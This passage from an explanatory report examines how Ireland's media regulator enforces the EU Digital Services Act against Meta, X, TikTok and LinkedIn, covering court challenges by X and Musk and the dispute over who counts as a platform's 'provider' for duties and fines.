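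Article 53 also allows an organisation to complain on a user's behalf. In April 2025 four groups did so for an Irish user of Facebook and Instagram: Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group; EDRi, a European network of such groups; GFF, a German organisation that brings civil rights cases; and Convocation Research + Design. They argued that Meta was not giving people proper access to a feed that doesn't rely on profiling. Because the user was in Ireland, the complaint went straight to Coimisiún na Meán.

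The regulator announced its two investigations into Meta's feeds on 5 May 2026, 13 months later. By then Dutch courts had ruled against Meta twice in a case that Bits of Freedom brought while the Irish assessment was under way. The second ruling, by the Court of Appeal in March 2026, confirmed that Meta was violating the DSA. The courts ordered Meta to remove the deceptive design and make the alternative feed easy to reach, but Meta changed its apps only for users in the Netherlands.

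In EDRi's *Ireland investigates Meta for breaching the DSA* (2026), the four groups welcomed the investigation but wrote that Meta's abuses had "already gone on for too long". They also objected that the regulator's communication with them was "limited and rather restricted", despite the public interest in the case and Meta's much greater resources. They asked for faster, more open investigations and more direct contact with the organisations that supply evidence.

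Coimisiún na Meán has not publicly explained why the complaint took 13 months. The closest to an explanation is a comment Evans made about investigations in general to the Irish Examiner in December 2025. "It takes as long as it takes to get it right," he said. He said that investigations involve several rounds of evidence and perhaps interviews, that the regulator was running them for the first time, and that the results must stand up in court.

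That is a reasonable defence of a slow investigation, especially since the regulator's decision could change Meta's apps across the EU. It is a weaker defence of the 13 months before the investigation opened, when the regulator only had to decide whether there was enough to investigate. The Dutch rulings suggest that the groups' complaint was strong enough to deserve an earlier start. They don't prove that Ireland could have finished as quickly, because a court hearing a dispute between two parties has a different task from a regulator building a case for a fine.

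EDRi's database of cases before the Irish regulator also includes a second complaint that GFF filed that April, about platforms that remove content or block accounts without explaining why. The database lists it as ongoing.

### X's challenge to the use of complaints

In October 2025 the regulator decided to pass information from complaints about X's internal appeal system to its supervision team for possible future investigation, and X asked the High Court to quash that decision, according to The Irish Times' *Social-media company X challenges Coimisiún na Meán over handling of complaints* (2026).

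The Irish Examiner's *X challenges media watchdog over handling of information from user complaints* reports X's argument that the regulator could not refer information from complaints it had already concluded or left undetermined. X also argued that the regulator could not later use information from specific complaints for broader investigations of X's systems. Coimisiún na Meán replied that its powers allowed it to refer relevant information to its supervisors and to appoint an officer to investigate.

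X asked for a stay to stop the regulator from using the information while the case was pending. It argued that an investigation could finish before the court ruled, which would make the case pointless, and that X would face legal uncertainty and unrecoverable costs. Judge Cian Ferriter refused the stay on 4 March 2026 in two joined cases (*X Internet Unlimited Company -v- Comisiún na Meán*). He found that X had overstated the harm to itself and understated the public interest in the "orderly operation" of the complaints process, according to The Irish Times' *X refused stay in Coimisiún na Meán challenge*. He added that the regulator was entitled to have its decisions treated as valid until a court decided otherwise. Later that month, the court ordered X to pay the regulator's legal costs for the application.

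The main hearing took place in July 2026. X's barrister, Neil Steen, said the regulator was turning complaints into "undead" complaints that an unknown officer in the supervision team could "reanimate" later. He accused the regulator of "kicking the can down the road" and said the delay damaged X because the regulator had publicly announced an investigation. Waterford News' *Elon Musk's 'X' accuses media watchdog of damaging its reputation* also reports his argument that the regulator had not given X notice and a chance to respond before a decision.

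X had a point that a referral leaves a company unsure when a complaint it has answered will be over. But a referral is not a finding against the company, and a formal investigation would give X another chance to defend itself. X's approach would also have made it much harder to detect a faulty system. A single user's failed appeal may look like an accident, and supervisors can see a pattern only by combining many such complaints, including old ones.

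On 8 October 2026 the High Court rejected X's central claim that the regulator was acting beyond its powers (summarised in The Irish Times, *Elon Musk's 'X' loses High Court challenge handling of complaints*, 2026). The court held that the regulator may refer information from DSA complaints to its supervision team, and that the team may keep the complaints to identify possible future compliance problems (O'Loughlin, *Elon Musk's X loses High Court challenge*, 2026). A closed complaint can therefore still help to start an investigation.

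X has more cases pending. In July 2026 it filed another five applications for judicial review, bringing its total since November 2025 to 12. The Irish Examiner's *Elon Musk's X brings another five judicial review actions* reports that the new ones are believed to challenge the regulator's decisions on individual complaints. Of the earlier seven, four also concerned DSA complaints, two concerned the investigation of X's appeal system and one was the appeal over the Online Safety Code. The total covers only cases brought by X's Irish company. Elon Musk and X Holdings separately challenged the investigation, and the High Court rejected their challenge in November 2026, according to Irish Legal News' *High Court*.

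The Irish Examiner suggested that X may be looking for a precedent it can use in similar cases. Irish law makes this strategy possible. The regulator does not rule on individual posts, but it makes a formal decision on each complaint, and a company can challenge each decision in court. If X's five new cases challenge the practice of referring information to supervisors, the October ruling makes them much less likely to succeed. The High Court was not expected to hear them before November 2026, and there appears to have been no ruling by early December.

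## Irish investigations and the dispute over who counts as the provider

Coimisiún na Meán opened its first formal DSA investigation, into X, on 12 November 2025, almost 21 months after it became Ireland's Digital Services Coordinator. Investigations into TikTok and LinkedIn followed on 2 December 2025, and two into Meta's feeds in May 2026. As of early December 2026, the regulator does not appear to have decided any of these cases, imposed a fine under the DSA or accepted binding commitments. A dispute over who provides X stalled that case for most of a year. Elon Musk and his holding company say that X's Irish subsidiary is the only provider, but the regulator thinks the provider may also include them.

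### How an investigation works

Cases under Part 8B of the Broadcasting Act usually begin with the platform supervision team. If the regulator has reason to suspect a breach, it can move the matter to its investigations team. This threshold is low because the investigation is meant to find out whether a breach occurred.

In October 2025, an "authorised person", who can order investigations for the regulator, directed an officer to investigate in the X case, according to Irish Legal News. A notice of commencement went out in November. The officer then gathers evidence, and the provider can answer the suspicions against it. Finally, the regulator decides whether the provider has broken the DSA.

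A provider that has broken the Digital Services Act faces a fine of up to 6% of turnover. The fine takes effect only if the Circuit Court or the High Court confirms it, even when the provider accepts the regulator's findings.

The alternative is a binding commitment agreement. During an investigation, the provider can promise specific measures, and the regulator can agree to them if it thinks they deal with the problem. Users could get a working appeals button much sooner this way than through a contested decision. However, the public may never learn whether the company broke the law, and other platforms get no precedent to follow. The provider can still be fined if it breaks the agreement.

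### X's appeals system

The investigation into X concerns the internal appeals that Article 20 requires. Coimisiún na Meán is examining whether people can appeal X's decision to leave up a post they reported for breaking the platform's own rules. It is also examining whether X tells people the outcome of their reports and that they have a right to appeal, and whether the appeals system is easy to find and use.

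The focus on X's own rules matters because platforms ban a good deal of legal content. Suppose X's terms prohibit a type of abuse that Irish law allows. A user who reports it can't go to the police or argue that the post is illegal, so an appeal to X may be the only practical way to have the decision reconsidered.

The case arose mainly from the supervision team's own concerns. The regulator had less than a month to work on the investigation before the litigation began. The High Court paused the investigation in December 2025 and lifted the pause in November 2026.

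### TikTok's and LinkedIn's reporting tools

The TikTok and LinkedIn cases came out of the review of reporting tools that the supervision team began in September 2024. The team became concerned that some platforms' designs could lead people to think they were reporting illegal content when they were really reporting a breach of the platform's terms. Coimisiún na Meán (2025) treats this as a possible dark pattern under Article 25. It also suspects that the two platforms' tools are hard to find or use, contrary to Article 16(1), and that they do not let people report child sexual abuse material anonymously. Article 16(2)(c) normally requires a person reporting illegal content to give a name and email address, but makes an exception for this material.

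Reporting content as illegal and reporting it as a breach of the platform's rules may look much the same to a user, but only a notice of illegal content triggers the platform's duties under Article 16. A clear enough notice also means that the platform knows about the content, and under Article 6 a hosting service can lose its protection from liability if it then fails to act promptly against illegal content. A platform therefore has some incentive to steer people towards reporting under its own rules. That doesn't show that TikTok or LinkedIn did so deliberately, and the regulator has not accused them of it.

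Several other providers made what the regulator called "significant changes" to their reporting tools after it contacted them. In December 2025 it was still assessing whether the changes worked, and it had asked other companies for more information. So far, the review's most visible results have come from supervision rather than formal investigations.

TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, has gone to court over the TikTok investigation. LinkedIn does not appear to have done the same, and the regulator has not announced an outcome in the LinkedIn case.

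### The argument about the provider

The DSA places its duties on "providers" but never defines the word, although Article 3 defines the services. The provider is presumably whoever provides the service, which is clear enough if a single company does everything, but less clear when a Dublin subsidiary contracts with European users, an American company owns the subsidiary, and one man controls the American company.

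X is organised in this way. Its Irish subsidiary is X Internet Unlimited Company (XIUC), and X Holdings Corp. owns XIUC through other companies. The regulator addressed its notice of commencement to the "provider of X in the European Union", without saying who that was, and sent it to XIUC, X Holdings and Musk. On 2 December 2025 lawyers for Musk and X Holdings demanded that the regulator withdraw it. Their argument can be set out in three steps:

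1. The regulator can open this kind of investigation only into a provider.
2. XIUC is the only provider of X in the EU, so Musk and X Holdings are not providers.
3. Even if that is in dispute, the regulator must decide whether they are providers before it investigates them, and it did not.

Musk and X Holdings argued in the High Court that XIUC is the only provider because they are based in the United States and have no contracts with EU users for the service. They also said that the European Commission had already designated XIUC as the only provider, according to EchoLive's *Elon Musk and X granted High Court permission*. Their argument treats owning or controlling a provider as different from providing the service.

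They could also point to the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large technology companies, which places its duties on an "undertaking" and defines the term to include a whole corporate group. Parliament and the Council passed both laws in 2022 and could have used the same word in the DSA if they had wanted its duties to reach parent companies.

The regulator takes a broader view. It believes Musk has "decisive influence" over X, the High Court heard in June 2026 (The Irish Times, *Irish media regulator believes Elon Musk has 'decisive influence' over X*, 2026). The phrase comes from EU competition law, under which a parent company can be liable for the conduct of a subsidiary over which it exercises decisive influence, so that a group acting as one business does not escape responsibility by dividing itself into separate companies. EU courts presume such influence when the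 parent owns all or nearly all of the subsidiary. The main legal question in the dispute is whether this reasoning also applies to the DSA.

The argument about timing can be settled separately. In its reply of 5 December 2025, the regulator said that the investigation was proper, that it would preserve everyone's rights, and that nobody would suffer prejudice before it ended. It seems right that the question can wait, because whether Musk exercises decisive influence depends on facts such as who sets X's policies and who can overrule the managers in Dublin. An investigation is the normal way to establish those facts, and the question would be very hard to investigate if the regulator had to know the answer first.

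But waiting burdens Musk and X Holdings, who have to respond to an investigation that may last years and end in a large fine, even though it may turn out that the regulator should never have included them.

### Whose turnover sets the maximum fine

Under Article 52 of the DSA, the maximum fine a national regulator can impose is 6% of the annual worldwide turnover "of the provider" concerned, so a wider definition of the provider can raise the maximum. Take a hypothetical Irish subsidiary with a turnover of €400 million, in a group with a turnover of €3 billion. If the subsidiary is the only provider, the maximum is €24 million. If the provider includes the parent and the regulator can count the group's turnover, the maximum is €180 million. A parent company therefore has a reason to contest the definition in court before anyone has found a breach.

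The DSA defines turnover as the amount derived by an "undertaking", within the meaning of Article 5(1) of the EU's Merger Regulation. "Undertaking" is a competition-law term that can cover several companies, which supports counting the whole group's turnover. However, the DSA does not mention Article 5(4), which contains the Merger Regulation's detailed rules for adding up a group's turnover, so a subsidiary could argue that only its own sales count.

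Musk's case raises a further problem because he is a person, not a company. If he is part of the provider, a regulator might try to count the turnover of his other businesses, even those unrelated to X. The Irish regulator has not said publicly that it would do this. Carolan's estimate that Meta could face a fine of $12 billion per violation also depends on counting the whole group's revenue. If the Irish subsidiary were the only provider and the rest of the group's revenue were excluded, the maximum fine would be based on the subsidiary's turnover alone.

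The definition of "provider" could also affect who has to pay a fine. A fine on the Irish subsidiary alone is a claim against that company, while a decision naming the parent and the owner might let the regulator pursue them.

### The Commission's decision on X

On 5 December 2025, the day the regulator replied to Musk's lawyers, the European Commission fined X €120 million, the first fine under the DSA. The Commission found that X's blue checkmark was misleading, that its public archive of advertisements fell short of the DSA's requirements, and that it had not given researchers proper access to public data.

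In the decision, the Commission also considered that the provider of X in the EU consisted of XIUC, X Holdings, X.AI Holdings Corp. and Musk himself, Irish Legal News reports. It found that X Holdings owned all of XIUC through subsidiaries and could exercise "decisive control" over it, and that Musk exercised decisive influence over X Holdings and therefore over XIUC.

This weakened the claim that the Commission regarded XIUC as the only provider. Whatever the Commission had said when it designated X as a very large platform, it considered the question directly in its later decision and reached a different answer. The decision may also limit what Irish courts can do, because Article 82 of the DSA prevents a national court from ruling against a Commission decision on the same matter. Musk could reply that the matter is different because the Commission's decision did not concern X's appeals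 system. It would still be odd to treat him as part of the provider of X for checkmarks but not for appeals.

The EU's Court of Justice, rather than the Commission, has the final say on what "provider" means, because it is a term of EU law.

### The High Court rulings on X

On 8 December 2025, Ms Justice Mary Rose Gearty gave Musk and X Holdings permission to challenge the investigation and ordered a stay. They asked the court to quash the decision to investigate and the notice, and to prohibit the regulator from continuing. XIUC obtained permission for a separate challenge. It argued that the officer had unlawfully changed the scope of the investigation, that the original direction was too ambiguous to be valid, and that the notice did not give details of the suspected breaches.

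Mr Justice Barry O'Donnell rejected Musk and X Holdings' case in November 2026 and lifted the stay ([2026] IEHC 785). He emphasised that they can bring proceedings on the same issues if the investigation goes against them. This is close to the regulator's position that their rights would be safe in the meantime. It also fits the Irish courts' general reluctance to interrupt an official process when the people affected can challenge the result.

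The ruling allows the regulator to investigate Musk and X Holdings, but they can still argue later that they are not part of the provider. To find against them, the regulator will need evidence of their role in X, and a court may then have to decide whether that role is enough to make them part of the provider. There has been no finding yet on X's appeals system, including in this ruling.

The judge intended the decision to be a "form of lead judgment" that would allow shorter rulings in the other cases, according to The Irish Times' *High Court rejects Elon Musk’s ‘lead’ challenge to Coimisiún na Meán investigation* (2026). In the next ruling, within weeks, the court refused an application by an arm of X, The Irish Times' *Elon Musk fails in second challenge against Irish media watchdog investigation protocols* (2026) reported on 7 December. Musk was a notice party, meaning he had an interest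 in the case but had not brought it. The applicant was almost certainly XIUC, which had named Musk as a notice party in its own challenge.

The second case dealt more clearly with the meaning of "provider". According to O'Loughlin (2026), in *Elon Musk fails in second challenge against Irish media watchdog*, lawyers, presumably the regulator's, successfully argued that the word could cover more than one legal entity and that X could not have it "atomised" for the purposes of legal argument. This matters for the regulator because, if a provider can consist of several companies or people, showing that XIUC provides X does not show that nobody else does. The regulator must still prove that Musk and X Holdings are part of the provider.

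No reports of an appeal against either ruling had appeared by 7 December, though the second ruling had only just come out. An appeal may need permission. Casemine's *Certified-Point Appeals under s.38 Broadcasting Act 2009* explains that X's appeal in the Online Safety Code case needed a High Court certificate under section 38 of the Broadcasting Act. If the same rule applies here, the meaning of "provider" seems a good candidate for a certificate, because the question is new, it affects several of the world's largest platforms, and the Court of Appeal could refer it to the Court of Justice.

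### ByteDance and Meta

ByteDance brought its case in 2025, soon after the regulator opened the TikTok investigation. Mr Justice Conleth Bradley gave judgment in *Bytedance Ltd -v- Coimisiún na Meán and Anor* [2026] IEHC 196 on 26 March 2026 (Bradley, 2026). He refused to stay the investigation, according to BP Intelligence Newsletters' *Legal & Court Judgments* (2026). That digest appears to be machine-written and is weak evidence on its own, but its account fits what happened next. By July the court had heard ByteDance's main challenge and had yet to rule on it, so the March judgment cannot have been the final one.

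If the newsletter is right, the regulator could keep investigating TikTok during the months when it could not investigate X. As of 7 December, there appears to have been no ruling on ByteDance's main challenge and no appeal over the stay.

Meta Platforms Inc., the American parent of Facebook and Instagram, made much the same argument as Musk. On 13 July 2026 Judge Gearty gave it permission to bring two challenges, one for each investigation into its feeds. Meta says that its subsidiary, Meta Platforms Ireland Ltd, is the sole provider of both services in the EU, and that the regulator therefore exceeded its powers by investigating the parent, according to Western People's *Facebook parent firm Meta launches legal challenge to Coimisiún na Meán investigations*. The cases were due back in court in October, and there appears to have been no ruling since.

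The X rulings make Meta's case harder, because High Court judges normally follow each other's decisions on the same point of law. Meta could try to show that its Irish subsidiary runs the two services with real independence. But that is a factual argument, and O'Donnell's ruling suggests that it belongs, at least at first, in the investigation.
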